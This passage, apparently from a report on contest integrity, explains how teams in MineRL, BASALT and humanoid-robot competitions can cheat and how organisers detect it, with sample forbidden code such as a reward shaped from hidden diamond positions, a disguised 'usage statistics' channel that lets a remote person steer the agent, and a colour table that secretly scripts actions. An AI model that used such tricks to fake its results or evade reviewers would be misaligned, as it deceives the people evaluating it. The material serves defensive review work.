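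Deleting large files is easy to automate, but a team can get around it by splitting a 200 MB model into ten files of 20 MB. BASALT 2022 therefore limited the total size of a team's own data as well as the size of each file. Public collections of Minecraft recordings counted towards the total if a team uploaded them, while the VPT models and the organisers' demonstrations did not. Milani and colleagues checked the 30 MB limit by hand.

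The following estimates show what such a cap can keep out. They count a megabyte as a million bytes.

| Material | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a billion weights | Two bytes a weight | 2,000 MB |
| Model with 15 million weights | Two bytes a weight | 30 MB |
| Small image network with 600,000 weights | Two bytes a weight | 1.2 MB |
| 82,000 labels on frames the organisers supplied | Five bytes a label | 0.41 MB |
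| Ten hours of demonstrated actions | 20 a second (720,000 steps), eight bytes each | 5.8 MB |
| Screen images for the same ten hours | 64 × 64 pixels, three bytes a pixel, uncompressed | 8,847 MB |
| Script of 10,000 lines | 40 bytes a line | 0.4 MB |

The cap excludes a model with a billion weights, but not every pretrained model. The network with 600,000 weights is a design that researchers have long used for Atari games, adjusted here for 64 × 64 images. A team could train one in advance on a simple task, such as chopping down trees, and the file would fit easily even under the 4 MB cap.

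Labels take up so little space because the organisers already have the images. In 2022 they supplied more than 600 hours of demonstrations, or about 43 million frames. Identifying one of those frames takes 26 bits, and a yes or no for each of KAIROS's 13 categories takes 13 more, for a total of 39 bits, or just under five bytes. If KAIROS had needed to upload its 81,888 images as well, they would have taken about 1,000 MB without compression.

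The actions in one step of play fit in eight bytes, with one bit for each of 32 keys and buttons and two bytes each for horizontal and vertical mouse movement. Even without the images, training code can replay these actions in the same Minecraft world to recreate much of what the player saw, although random events in the game may make the replay diverge from the original. A team can also have the agent repeat a short recording unchanged, much as KAIROS did when its agent built a house.

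Lowering the cap would not solve the problem, because a cap low enough to exclude KAIROS's labels (under 0.41 MB) would also exclude most of the datasets that honest teams want to declare. A dishonest team could still get below it by storing one label for each run of similar frames. File caps are useful against large pretrained models, but they can't stop a team from hiding labels, recorded actions or scripts.

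### Feedback that no person gave

A limit measured in hours makes sense only if people give the feedback, but in 2021 NotYourRL generated its preference comparisons from fixed rules, such as always preferring a human player's clip to the agent's.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the learned reward did not help the agent because the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but conveyed too little about the task. For example, a network might predict most of the preferences by recognising how human players turn the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls. NotYourRL reported using the rules, so it made no false claim.

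The organisers had themselves recommended testing code with artificial preferences. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues noted that the Diamond tasks have a programmed reward, which a team can use to simulate a person comparing two clips. The simulation uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as KAIROS's 2022 entry, with each reward multiplied by a number β.

A lower β makes the simulated person less reliable. If clip A earns 2 points more than clip B, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of choosing A from 88% to 73%, and at β = 0 the chance is 50%. Simulating a person helps a team find bugs without paying anyone. But a program can also easily produce a file of preferences with a believable number of human-like mistakes, so the file alone is poor evidence that people made the choices.

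BASALT's own tasks have no programmed reward, so a team faking preferences for them would need another source of judgement, which today could be a general AI model that accepts images or video. Developers of language models already use AI judges openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label preference pairs. The models received almost the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples.

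AI labelling is a legitimate method when a team declares it, but organisers of a contest on human feedback have to decide whether to accept it. If they do, hours are the wrong unit for limiting labelling, because a model can make thousands of comparisons in the time a person needs for a hundred. Organisers could limit the number of comparisons or count the model's work towards the computing budget.

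### How often hired workers use language models

A team can also unknowingly make a false claim about human feedback if the people it hires use a language model to do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often this happens. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT. The classifier flagged 15 of the 46 summaries at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model.

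More recent results vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. They flagged people who said they had used AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. This included 83.7% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. They could not independently confirm who had used a language model, and some people on Mechanical Turk may have said they had because they were clicking at random, which is no better for anyone buying feedback. On Prolific, nobody admitted to using AI, including the people whose behaviour suggested it, so asking workers is not a reliable check.

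Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions. Their total AI use could be higher, because most of them also used other AI services, but the rate across Prolific could be lower, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

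About half of the assisted submissions included answers in a fixed format, such as choices or ratings, so workers may use AI for preference comparisons as well as for writing. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This matters for a small contest, which may get all its feedback from a handful of people. A team that recruited three workers at random from a similar group would have a 14% chance of including at least one of these heavy users. Most teams would therefore get almost entirely human feedback, but a few would get a large share of theirs from AI.

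Paying for work and checking it afterwards doesn't seem to discourage people from using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. The researchers who ran those studies approved and paid for all 60. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems submitted "GPT-generated thought processes" and other spam in 2023 and 2024, and that many still got paid.

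Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed language-model use. Of these, 25 removed the suspect answers and six kept them without any special treatment. Twenty-eight of the 44 counted unusually fast work as a sign of language-model use, but in the survey by Xu and Malkin, the suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using speed as a test.

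None of these studies tested people who compare videos of Minecraft agents. Pasting a paragraph into a chatbot is easier than showing it two clips, so the rate of AI use may be lower for video comparisons, at least until more workers use AI agents that can operate a browser. The studies show that a team's choice of platform can matter a great deal, so organisers should ask where each team found its workers.

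### What a feedback log should record

BASALT 2022's disclosure rules did not require teams to submit a record of the feedback itself. A usable record would list every demonstration, label, correction and comparison, including those the team later discarded. Without the discarded ones, organisers can't tell how much human time went into an entry.

For a worker's comparison of two clips, the entry would record a code for the worker, where the team recruited them and which version of the instructions they had read. It would identify both clips, the version of the agent that produced each one and which clip appeared on the left. It would also record when the clips appeared, when the worker answered, the answer (which could be "can't tell") and the training run that used it. It would show whether the answer came from a person, a fixed rule, an AI model or a person using an AI model. An entry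 for an image label would identify the frame instead of the clips, and an entry for a demonstration would identify the game world and the full recording.

The recorded times let organisers add up the hours and spot answers that came too fast. Someone who chooses between two 30-second clips after four seconds has not watched them. If workers also type explanations or corrections, the log can record when they paste text. Xu and Malkin found it suspicious when someone both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from outside. Switching between browser tabs was a weak indicator on its own, and the number of mouse clicks did not help. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of respondents shared closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. Collecting this information requires consent, and Xu and Malkin told participants in advance what they would record.

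Such a log would be small, about 16 MB for KAIROS's labels at 200 bytes an entry. Organisers should exempt it from the file cap so that teams don't have to choose between keeping good records and uploading data.

During retraining, the organisers can log live feedback on their own machine. For everything else, they depend on the team's own log, and a team that can simulate preferences can also invent when people gave them. Organisers could make this harder by asking each team for a weekly fingerprint of its log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any entry changes. A team could then no longer write the whole log after the deadline or quietly delete entries to get under the limit. It could still enter false information as it went along, but it would have to start before it knew whether its agent was good enough for anyone to check.

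## Setting test conditions that defeat scripts and hidden operators

A team can falsify its records, but the organisers decide where and how its agent runs. By changing the test, they can make some kinds of cheating useless without having to detect them. Diamond's organisers relied on this more than BASALT's did, because only Diamond banned scripts.

### What each change targets

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same terrain. A team that knew the test seeds could record a person walking to the nearest diamond and have its agent repeat the key presses. Both tracks of Diamond 2021 therefore used seeds the teams had not seen. Organisers also have to keep the seeds secret between submissions. Guss and colleagues report that in 2020 the contest system gave teams logs to help them fix failed entries, but left out those from sensitive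 parts of the evaluation.

Unseen seeds defeat memorised routes but not scripts that react to what is on the screen. X3's colour filters, for example, didn't depend on knowing the seed. Organisers can defeat colour rules by changing the textures, the images drawn on the surfaces of blocks. If stone turns from grey to brown, a rule that detects grey pixels will miss it. In the 2019 contest, Milani and colleagues gave teams one alternative set of textures for practice and used another, unseen set in the final round. The change is fair to learning methods only if the agent trains with the new textures too. In its 2020 rules, AIcrowd promised a private copy of the human demonstrations, re-rendered to match the changed game.

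A script that runs a fixed sequence of actions may need no information from the screen, so new textures don't affect it. Organisers can instead change what the actions do. Suppose a script builds a wall by placing a block, turning 10 degrees and placing another. If the same command now turns the agent 15 degrees, the wall comes out crooked. Diamond's organisers altered the actions in the 2019 final, and in 2020 they also changed some of the game's dynamics.

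The other two measures isolate the agent without changing the game. Minecraft stores the positions of all blocks, including diamonds, and code running alongside it could try to read them from its memory or files. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the organisers ran Minecraft in a separate container in 2021, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and processes, so that the agent received only the official observations and rewards. This protected both training and testing in Diamond's final round, because both took place on the organisers' machines. BASALT teams trained their agents on their own computers, where no container could stop them from using hidden game data as a reward.

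Cutting the network stops the agent's code from sending details of the test to its team, which could use them in any remaining submissions. It also stops anyone from steering the agent remotely. The 2019 organisers isolated submissions completely but later made exceptions for approved public models, which left a possible route for other messages. Organisers can close this route by downloading the models themselves and disconnecting the machine before the test begins.

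That doesn't work for an entry that consults a commercial language model over the internet during the test. A request to the model and a request to a person can look the same from outside. Organisers who allow such entries could send all requests through their own relay, which would pass them only to the approved model and keep a copy of each exchange.

### The missing leaders of 2019

MeatMountain, xt and shadowyzy led the first round of Diamond 2019 with scores of 48.42, 46.75 and 37.82, using agents they had trained themselves in the ordinary game. In the second round, the organisers trained every entry from scratch with new textures and altered actions, and none of the three teams appears in the published top nine. They may have relied on scripts that broke when the game changed, but these results alone do not prove it.

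The paper doesn't say why they are missing. The organisers checked first-round entries against the rules before choosing the finalists, so they may have excluded some or all of these teams. A team could also have withdrawn, submitted training code that crashed, or scored less than the 7.87 that earned ninth place. Only the last two explanations involve the new conditions, and either could apply to a team that hadn't used a script.

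Milani and colleagues note that the top three teams in the second round averaged 48.27, compared with 44.33 for the top three in the first, even though the second-round agents had trained in an unfamiliar environment. But no team belongs to both groups, so the comparison can't show that any method still performed well after the change.

Six teams appear in both lists. CDS rose from 29.62 to 61.61, mc_rl from 27.43 to 42.41 and i4DS from 23.96 to 40.80. CraftRL fell from 33.15 to 23.81, while UEFDRL and TD240 each lost less than four points. The average for the six rose from 25.5 to 33.6. These figures still combine the effects of altering the game and improving the methods, because each finalist received $1,500 of computing credit and could submit up to five versions of its training code. CDS may have doubled its score by improving its method, and CraftRL may have done worse because it had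 grouped basic actions into longer ones and those actions changed. To separate the effects, organisers would have to train the same code twice, once in the ordinary game and once in the altered one. This would double the cost of the final but show how much each method depended on the original game.

### How MineRL 2020 scrambled the game

New textures solved only part of the problem. Milani and colleagues found that teams had put a lot of effort into adapting the list of actions by hand, and Guss and colleagues later wrote that some entries in 2019 had used small skills shaped by hand. For the 2020 contest, the organisers introduced obfuscation, which re-encodes actions and observations as numbers without readable meaning.

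In the ordinary interface, actions have labels such as "attack" or "craft planks", and the agent sees a labelled list of what it is carrying. In the obfuscated version, the agent receives 64 numbers between −1 and 1 in place of that list, and must send back another 64 numbers in the same range to act.

One neural network, the encoder *g*, turns a real action or observation into 64 numbers, and a second, the decoder *f*, does the reverse. When the agent sends its numbers, the decoder converts them into commands for the game. The organisers also encoded the human demonstrations, so that agents could still learn by imitation.

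Guss and colleagues trained the two networks to make the following quantity, called a loss, as small as possible:

L = E_y [ d(f(g(y)), y) + Hinge(g(y), Z) ] + E_z [ Hinge(f(z), X) ]

Here X is the set of valid actions or observations, and Z is the box. E_y averages over examples y drawn from X, and E_z averages over random points z in the box.

The reconstruction term, d(f(g(y)), y), measures how much an action changes when the encoder scrambles it and the decoder restores it. For quantities such as a camera angle, d is the squared difference. For choices such as which item to craft, d is cross-entropy, which grows as the decoder gives the right option less probability. When the term is close to zero, different actions have different codes and the decoder can recover every real action from its code, so an agent can still do everything a player can.

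The next term, Hinge(g(y), Z), keeps the codes inside the box. It adds up how far each of the 64 numbers lies outside the range from −1 to 1:

Hinge(z, Z) = Σ max(0, |z_i| − 1)

A value of 0.9 incurs no penalty, and a value of 1.3 incurs a penalty of 0.3. Teams need a known range because neural networks learn badly from inputs of unpredictable size.

The final term, Hinge(f(z), X), applies the same kind of penalty in the opposite direction. It penalises the decoder if random points in the box turn into impossible actions. This matters because an agent early in training sends more or less random numbers, and each of them has to do something in the game.

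The organisers trained the networks until the error was at most 10⁻¹². The box needed at least as many dimensions as the real actions and observations, since otherwise different actions would have had to share codes. They kept it to 64 dimensions so that agents could still learn within the computing limit.

The codes are hard to read because of the randomness in the networks, not because of any of these terms. Another pair of networks, started from different random values, can reach an equally low loss with completely different codes. The organisers also changed the encoding for the final round.

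A toy version with two numbers instead of 64 shows how this defeats a script. The codes are invented.

| Real action | Code in Round 1 | Code in Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.8, −0.3) | (−0.6, 0.1) |
| Craft planks | (−0.4, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Look up | (0.1, −0.9) | (−0.4, 0.7) |

Suppose a programmer wants the rule "if the agent has a log, craft planks". In the Round 1 recordings, the programmer notices that the second number in the observation rises above 0.5 when a player picks up a log, and that players then send (−0.4, 0.7) to craft planks. The rule becomes "if the second number is above 0.5, send (−0.4, 0.7)". In Round 2 the second number no longer tracks logs and (−0.4, 0.7) makes the agent look up, so the rule makes the agent look up at arbitrary moments. The programmer can't repair the rule, because the new codes appear only on the organisers' machines. A learning algorithm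 runs on those machines and can learn the new codes from the re-encoded demonstrations.

### How teams responded

Guss and colleagues concluded that obfuscation "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions and engineering features by hand. They wrote this before the organisers disqualified the 2020 winner for breaking the rules, so "completely" may be too strong. Still, according to the published methods, at least four of the top nine teams in 2020 used K-means on the experts' actions instead of trimming the list of actions by hand, as teams had in 2019.

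MineRL's official tutorial, *K-means exploration*, sorts 100,000 recorded actions into about 30 groups and uses the average of each group to stand for all the actions in it. At each step, the agent then picks one of these averages instead of producing a code of 64 exact numbers. The team NoActionWasted could not train a successful agent on the raw codes and found this grouping crucial.

Grouping by similarity can lose actions that matter. Crafting commands are so rare that they may disappear into a group of more common actions. NoActionWasted used 150 groups to avoid this. The participant karolisram (2021) reported in *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that agents sometimes ended up with no action for looking up. Another team, MajiManji, kept a separate list of actions that were rare overall but appeared in most recordings, and its agent occasionally tried one at random. Nobody had to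 know that these were crafting commands, so the same method could work in a different game. The organisers wanted to encourage this kind of method.

Obfuscation also made the contest harder for honest teams. The average score of the top nine in the final round fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020. Without the disqualified winner's score, the 2020 average would have been about 8. Some of the drop may be due to shorter training time, which the organisers cut from six days to four.

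### What obfuscation left open

The 64 × 64 pixel screen image stayed readable, which Guss and colleagues list as a limitation, though they also wanted to promote research on learning from pixels. A programmer could no longer write "if the agent has a log" but could still write "if the middle of the picture is brown". The organisers had only the new textures and their own inspection of the code to guard against such rules.

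Older data could also reveal the codes. In a forum thread titled *can we use demonstrations given last year*, a participant complained that the 2020 demonstrations were hard to understand and asked about using the readable ones from 2019 to locate particular actions. If a team can match a readable recording to its obfuscated copy, it can work out what the codes mean. Even similar recordings could help, because the pictures and rewards show roughly when a player chopped down a tree. Organisers who introduce obfuscation in the second year of a contest should record new demonstrations or assume that teams can partly decode the old ones.

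A dictionary for Round 1 is useless in Round 2, but a program could build a new one each time. It could start by sending each of its 30 grouped actions in turn and recording how the picture changes. If the view moves towards the sky, that action means "look up". The program could then follow a script written in terms of these meanings. This would break the 2020 rules, which banned any attempt to bypass the obfuscation, but the changed encoding would not prevent it, so someone would have to find the program in the code.

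Changing the game itself would be a stronger defence. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, a notebook for the following year's contest, told teams that their methods for handling the codes should work even in "a completely new environment". Guss and colleagues had proposed testing this directly by adding a training run in another game, translated into the same kind of number box. A hidden script for making pickaxes would be useless there. The organisers would need demonstrations and a suitable reward for the second game, which would take much more work than changing textures.

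### Why obfuscation suits feedback contests less well

Obfuscation is practical in Diamond because a program awards the points, and nobody has to understand the agent's inputs or outputs while it trains. In BASALT, people have to see the behaviour to compare, correct or judge it. Someone who labels caves needs a readable image, so the organisers could not scramble it. In 2022, BASALT agents acted on the screen image alone, so there was no inventory list to obfuscate either.

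Scrambling only the actions would keep the videos watchable, but it would make corrections awkward. A person watching the agent may want to tell it to pour the water now, and the organisers' software would have to translate "pour" into the agent's code. The team would struggle to check the translation because its own data would be unreadable. Altering what the keys do would be even worse for people giving demonstrations, who would have to relearn the game first.

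New textures would affect the judging, since a rater asked to choose the more beautiful waterfall might well react differently to orange water. The game can draw the same moment with different textures, so organisers could give the agent an altered picture and show the rater the ordinary one. But the altered textures would still penalise honest teams that built on VPT, which learned from Minecraft videos.

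Unseen worlds and a separate container cause none of these problems. Cutting off network access is simple during the test but not during retraining, because BASALT's contractors gave live feedback over a remote connection. The organisers need to restrict that connection to feedback, or the training program could use it to exchange files or receive instructions from the team.

### Remote control in robot contests

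If organisers disconnect the computer running a Minecraft agent, a remote operator has few ways to reach it. Robots are harder to isolate because they arrive with their own computers and often their own radios. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in 2025, teams could steer their robots by remote control in most events. Beijing Municipal Government's *Official Registration Now Open for 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games* lists freestyle gymnastics and dance as exceptions in which robots had to be fully autonomous. An earlier announcement, Beijing Municipal Government's *World Humanoid Robot Games Are Coming!*, made each team responsible for its own network connection. Organisers who don't run the network can't easily monitor it or switch it off.

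"Autonomous" here means that nobody steers the robot during the event. A robot performing a dance that a programmer wrote move by move could meet that definition, so a contest about learning needs the measures against scripts as well as a rule against operators.

In the 2026 Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots, autonomous and remote-controlled robots ran the same course and were ranked together. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the organisers multiplied each remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2. More than 100 teams took part, about 40% of them with autonomous navigation. An official quoted by the Belt and Road Portal said the multiplier was meant to encourage research on autonomy.

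The multiplier decided the race. A remote-controlled robot made by Honor finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The multiplier raised its time to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, well behind the autonomous winner's 50 minutes and 26 seconds. If its run had counted as autonomous, it would have won by just over two minutes. Nothing suggests that any team lied about its robot, but the example shows that a false label could change who wins.

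The organisers assigned a judge in a golf cart to each robot to record violations, battery changes and penalties. Timing chips and pressure mats recorded when the robots passed each checkpoint. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) reported before the race that the rules required remote operators to stay in their vehicles unless leaving was absolutely necessary. Li (2026) adds that people could intervene with robots in the autonomous group in only four situations.

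A judge in a cart can catch someone who runs beside a supposedly autonomous robot with a controller. The same judge would have trouble telling whether an engineer on a laptop is checking the battery level or steering, and could not see an operator in another part of the city. The official account of the race mentions no monitoring of radio signals, and checkpoint times don't show who chose a robot's path.

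For the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, the organisers used different rules for different events. *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* (Yang, 2026) reports that the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay became fully autonomous. In the obstacle race, the organisers dropped the multiplier for control mode to test how reliably robots could cross difficult ground.

Dropping the multiplier removes the motive to hide an operator, since a team gains nothing by calling its robot autonomous. But requiring autonomy makes the motive stronger than it was in the half-marathon, because a team whose robot can't navigate alone must now withdraw or cheat. The stricter rule therefore needs better checks. Yang's report describes none, and the organisers had little time for elaborate ones, since Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists 1,301 sessions across 51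 events. For cheerleading, where robots also had to perform without remote control, Beijing Municipal Government's *Street Dance, Samba and More* describes a panel of nine judges whose highest and lowest scores don't count. That protects the score from one biased judge but doesn't reveal a hidden operator, because a remotely controlled routine can look as good as an autonomous one.

### Tests for scripts and operators

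Organisers could run the following tests on a finalist's agent or robot. The first and third are much easier in a simulator.

| Test | Fixed script | Live operator | Honest entries that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the same recorded input to the agent twice | Passes | Fails | Agents that choose actions at random |
| Change the starting position or move an object | Usually fails | Usually passes | Agents trained on too little variety |
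| Run the game much faster than normal | Passes | Fails | Agents that use large, slow models |
| Cut the connection | Passes | Fails | Robots that use an outside computer, or stop when they lose the signal |

Organisers can test for a hidden human operator by recording what an agent saw during one attempt, feeding those images to it twice and comparing its actions. Software normally gives the same output for the same input, but a person can't repeat thousands of mouse movements exactly. Running the agent twice with the same world seed is a weaker test, because random events in the game may make the two attempts diverge. Many honest agents also choose actions at random. The 2021 starter agent, for example, calculated a probability for each of 100 actions and drew one. Organisers therefore have to fix the agent's random numbers and allow for small differences in hardware arithmetic.

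Sudden changes are better at exposing scripts. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes an event at the 2026 Games in which a robot had to pick up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turn the timer dial. A judge could move the tongs a few centimetres after the robot had started. A robot following a fixed sequence would close its hand on nothing, while one that watches its hand could adjust. A human operator would adjust too, so passing this test doesn't show who is in control.

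Running a simulator faster than normal can expose a hidden human operator. Kanervisto and colleagues give a maximum speed of 300 steps per second for MineRL, 15 times the normal speed. At that rate the five-minute waterfall task takes 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to steer. However, the simulator waits for the agent's next action, so organisers also need to limit how long each action can take. A model that needs half a second per action would take 50 minutes over the 6,000 steps and fail the test even if no human was helping it. For such agents, disconnecting the test machine from the network makes more sense.

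Cutting the connection is the most direct check for a hidden operator on a real course, but also the most dangerous. The winning robot in Beijing averaged about 7 metres per second, so it would cover 70 metres during a ten-second interruption. Organisers should run this test before the race, at low speed and on a course with a few turns, and leave a separate channel open for an emergency stop. Some robots without a hidden operator will also halt when they lose contact, which is a sensible safety feature, so teams need to know about the test early enough to separate that feature from the robot's navigation. A robot that passes could still have an operator on race day unless the organisers also control its radio then.

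Agents that often fail anyway are difficult to test with any of these methods. WinOrGoHome's agent, the best in Diamond's open track, found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. If organisers changed the textures and it then failed four times in a row, that would mean very little, because it would do so 39% of the time with no change. They would need 20 failures in a row to bring that figure below 1%, which could take up to five hours of game time. They would need fewer episodes if they measured something the agent usually achieves, such as collecting its first log, and compared the rate before and after the change.

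Even a clear drop doesn't prove that someone wrote a script. An agent trained by imitation may have seen only grey stone, and it can fail on brown stone for the same reason a colour rule does. The 2019 practice textures helped because teams could check before the final whether their methods depended on the usual colours. Organisers can do the same for other changes by announcing the kind of change and keeping the exact one secret.

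## Inspecting the submitted code, data and logs

When an agent fails after a change of textures, the organisers have to read its code to find out why. An entry can run to thousands of lines, most of them harmless, so a reviewer can save time by starting from the action the agent sends to the game and the weights that training saves, then working backwards to everything that affects them. An outside influence has to come from a file, the game program, a hand-written branch, a person or an array of numbers stored with the entry. The examples below follow Diamond's research-track rules, except the one on human input, which follows BASALT's.

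### Tracing what reaches the agent

The reviewer first lists every file the training code reads. An operating system can log each file a program opens. Logging is safer than searching the code for "read", because a program can assemble a file name from fragments.

```
# allowed
policy = new_network(random_seed = 7)
policy.train(read("official_demonstrations"))

# forbidden
policy = new_network(random_seed = 7)
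policy.set_weights(join(read("docs/images/*")))
policy.train(read("official_demonstrations"))
```

The forbidden version differs by one line. Its "images" are pieces of a network that the team trained earlier, each small enough to fit under the file size cap. No image viewer could display them, so the reviewer should list the files and open a few.

Calls to the game program are easier to trace. Under AIcrowd's rules for 2021, an entry could interact with Minecraft only through the "step" function, which sends an action and returns the next observation and reward. Any other request for information from the game is suspect.

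```
# allowed
obs, reward, done = env.step(action)

# forbidden
obs, reward, done = env.step(action)
reward = reward + 1 / env.world.distance_to("diamond_ore")
```

Here the agent earns extra reward for approaching diamonds it can't see. The reviewer should also find every line that starts a copy of the game, since a second copy running in the background could collect experience outside the budget of eight million frames.

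Reviewers next check the branches in the code that choose an action or a skill. Milani and colleagues give an example of a banned switch in which the choice depends on how many wood logs the agent has collected.

```
# allowed: the controller is a trained network
skill = controller.choose(obs)

# forbidden
if obs.logs >= 4: skill = CRAFT
else:             skill = CHOP

# forbidden, without an "if"
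skill = [CHOP, CRAFT][int(obs.logs >= 4)]
```

The last two versions do the same thing, so a search for "if" would miss one of them. In an obfuscated contest the condition would be harder to recognise, because it would compare one of 64 unlabelled numbers with a constant such as 0.31. The reviewer can ask the team where the constant came from. BASALT's reviewers can skip this trace, because its rules allow all three versions.

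A person can influence an entry through a keyboard, a network connection or a file that changes while the program runs. BASALT allows some human input, so the reviewer has to check who supplies it and when.

```
# allowed: the organisers' contractor answers during retraining
choice = feedback.ask(clip_a, clip_b)
reward_model.update(clip_a, clip_b, choice)

# forbidden during the test
reply = send_usage_statistics(obs)
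action = reply or policy.act(obs)
```

A function that sends statistics doesn't need to return anything the agent needs. This one sends the observation to someone who can reply with the next action, and the learned policy takes over only when no reply comes.

The last trace to look for is stored numbers. Diamond let teams rescale observations using statistics from the official data, and these permitted numbers are hard to tell apart from any others.

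```
# allowed
mean, spread = statistics(read("official_demonstrations"))
obs = (obs - mean) / spread

# forbidden
table = read("colour_correction.csv")
scores = policy.scores(obs) + table.nearest(centre_colour(obs))
action = highest(scores)
```

Anyone can rerun the line that calculates the mean, but the submission includes the colour table without anything that produces it. The table might look like this (the numbers are invented).

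| Red, green, blue | Correction 1, 2, 3 | What the row does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 9, 0, 0 | Brown like a tree trunk: attack |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.85 | 0, 9, 0 | Blue like water: jump |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 9 | Grey like stone: turn away |

The file itself would contain only the first two columns. Suppose the network gives each of the three actions a score between −3 and 3, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Adding 9 to an action's score raises it to at least 6, which is more than the network can give any other action, so the "colour correction" table is a script, written as numbers, that determines every action.

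To check such a file, the reviewer asks for the program that made it, runs that program on the official data and compares the output with the file. If the team can't supply the program, the reviewer can shuffle the corrections and watch the agent. Shuffling real colour corrections would distort the picture, but shuffling these would make the agent start attacking water.

Neural network weights are also stored numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the network learned a skill legitimately, so organisers have to rerun the training to check.

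### The committee's workload in Diamond 2019

In the first round of Diamond 2019, teams made more than 540 submissions. A committee reviewed each team's best entry, and the 13 highest-scoring entries that complied with the rules went on to the final. Milani and colleagues report that the limits on training time and game samples were easy to enforce because a machine can count both. The restriction on domain knowledge was the only rule that was hard to enforce. The committee had to read the code to look for manually specified policies, which took more working hours than the organisers had expected.

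They give no total. As a rough estimate, if an entry has 5,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 13 entries would take about 217 hours, or more than five working weeks for one person. Any violation adds to this, because under AIcrowd's 2021 rules the organisers hear any appeal, remove the entry and evaluate further submissions until the final is full.

Kanervisto and colleagues report that in 2021, when the final had 15 places, the organisers manually checked the training and evaluation code in both rounds. Checking the evaluation code matters because a script can be in the program that runs the finished agent without appearing in the training code. In doubtful cases the organisers asked the team for an explanation, which can be much faster than working out what someone else's function is for. However, reading the code had not kept the 2020 winner, later disqualified,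 out of the published results.

Organisers could pass some of this work to the teams by having each finalist submit a short inventory of its code. It would list every file the code reads, every call to the game, every branch that affects an action, every channel for human input and the program that produced each stored array. An honest team could write this in an afternoon. The reviewer would check the inventory and search the code for anything missing from it. A team that had cheated would have to leave something out or describe it falsely, and organisers could rule on an omission or a false description more easily than on a suspicious-looking function.

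### The PetFinder winner

In 2019 a team called Bestpetting cheated in a contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning competitions, and won the first prize of $10,000. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal welfare platform, had asked for programs that predict from a pet's online profile how quickly it will find a home. The team kept its win for nine months.

Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes a team that obtained real outcomes for the pets in the hidden test, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. The team encoded these answers and hid them in its data. According to DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy*, the answers were in what looked like a random identifier for each row. The Vice article quotes PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, and the person who uncovered the fraud.

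The code that decoded the answers was spread over many layers of function calls with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". It substituted the real answer for only one pet in ten. Koh wrote that this was to keep the final score "realistic".

Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, found the trick after volunteering to help PetFinder.my build the winning entries into its website. He calculated that without the hidden answers the winning entry would have scored 0.427526 and finished in about 100th place. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because correct answers for a tenth of the pets should have raised the score only from 0.43 to about 0.48. If the true score was closer to 0.48, the score alone gave little reason for suspicion.

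Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible, who held the site's highest rank. He apologised and said he had wanted ranking points, not money. Reducing the prizes therefore won't remove every motive to cheat.

DataRobot notes that no one found a problem until PetFinder.my tried to use the entry. Someone who reads code only to check that it looks like a reasonable solution will see nothing wrong, because the functions look reasonable. Minixhofer had to make the program work on pets that were never in the contest, so he had to understand what each input was for, including a random identifier that should not help predict when a dog will be adopted.

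Organisers can build the same kind of obstacle into their review. If Kaggle had replaced every identifier with a new random one and run the program again, an honest entry's score would have stayed about the same, while Bestpetting's should have dropped to about 0.43. Reviewers can replace any input that ought to be irrelevant and measure the effect. Before anyone receives a prize, they could also ask a rival team to adapt each winning entry to a slightly different task, because rivals know what honest methods can achieve and have a reason to look closely.

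In MineRL, teams could not store the answers to the test, because they didn't know the test worlds. But they could hide a script under an unremarkable name, several layers down, and use it sparingly. In MakeWaterfall, for example, the agent needs to pour the water only once.

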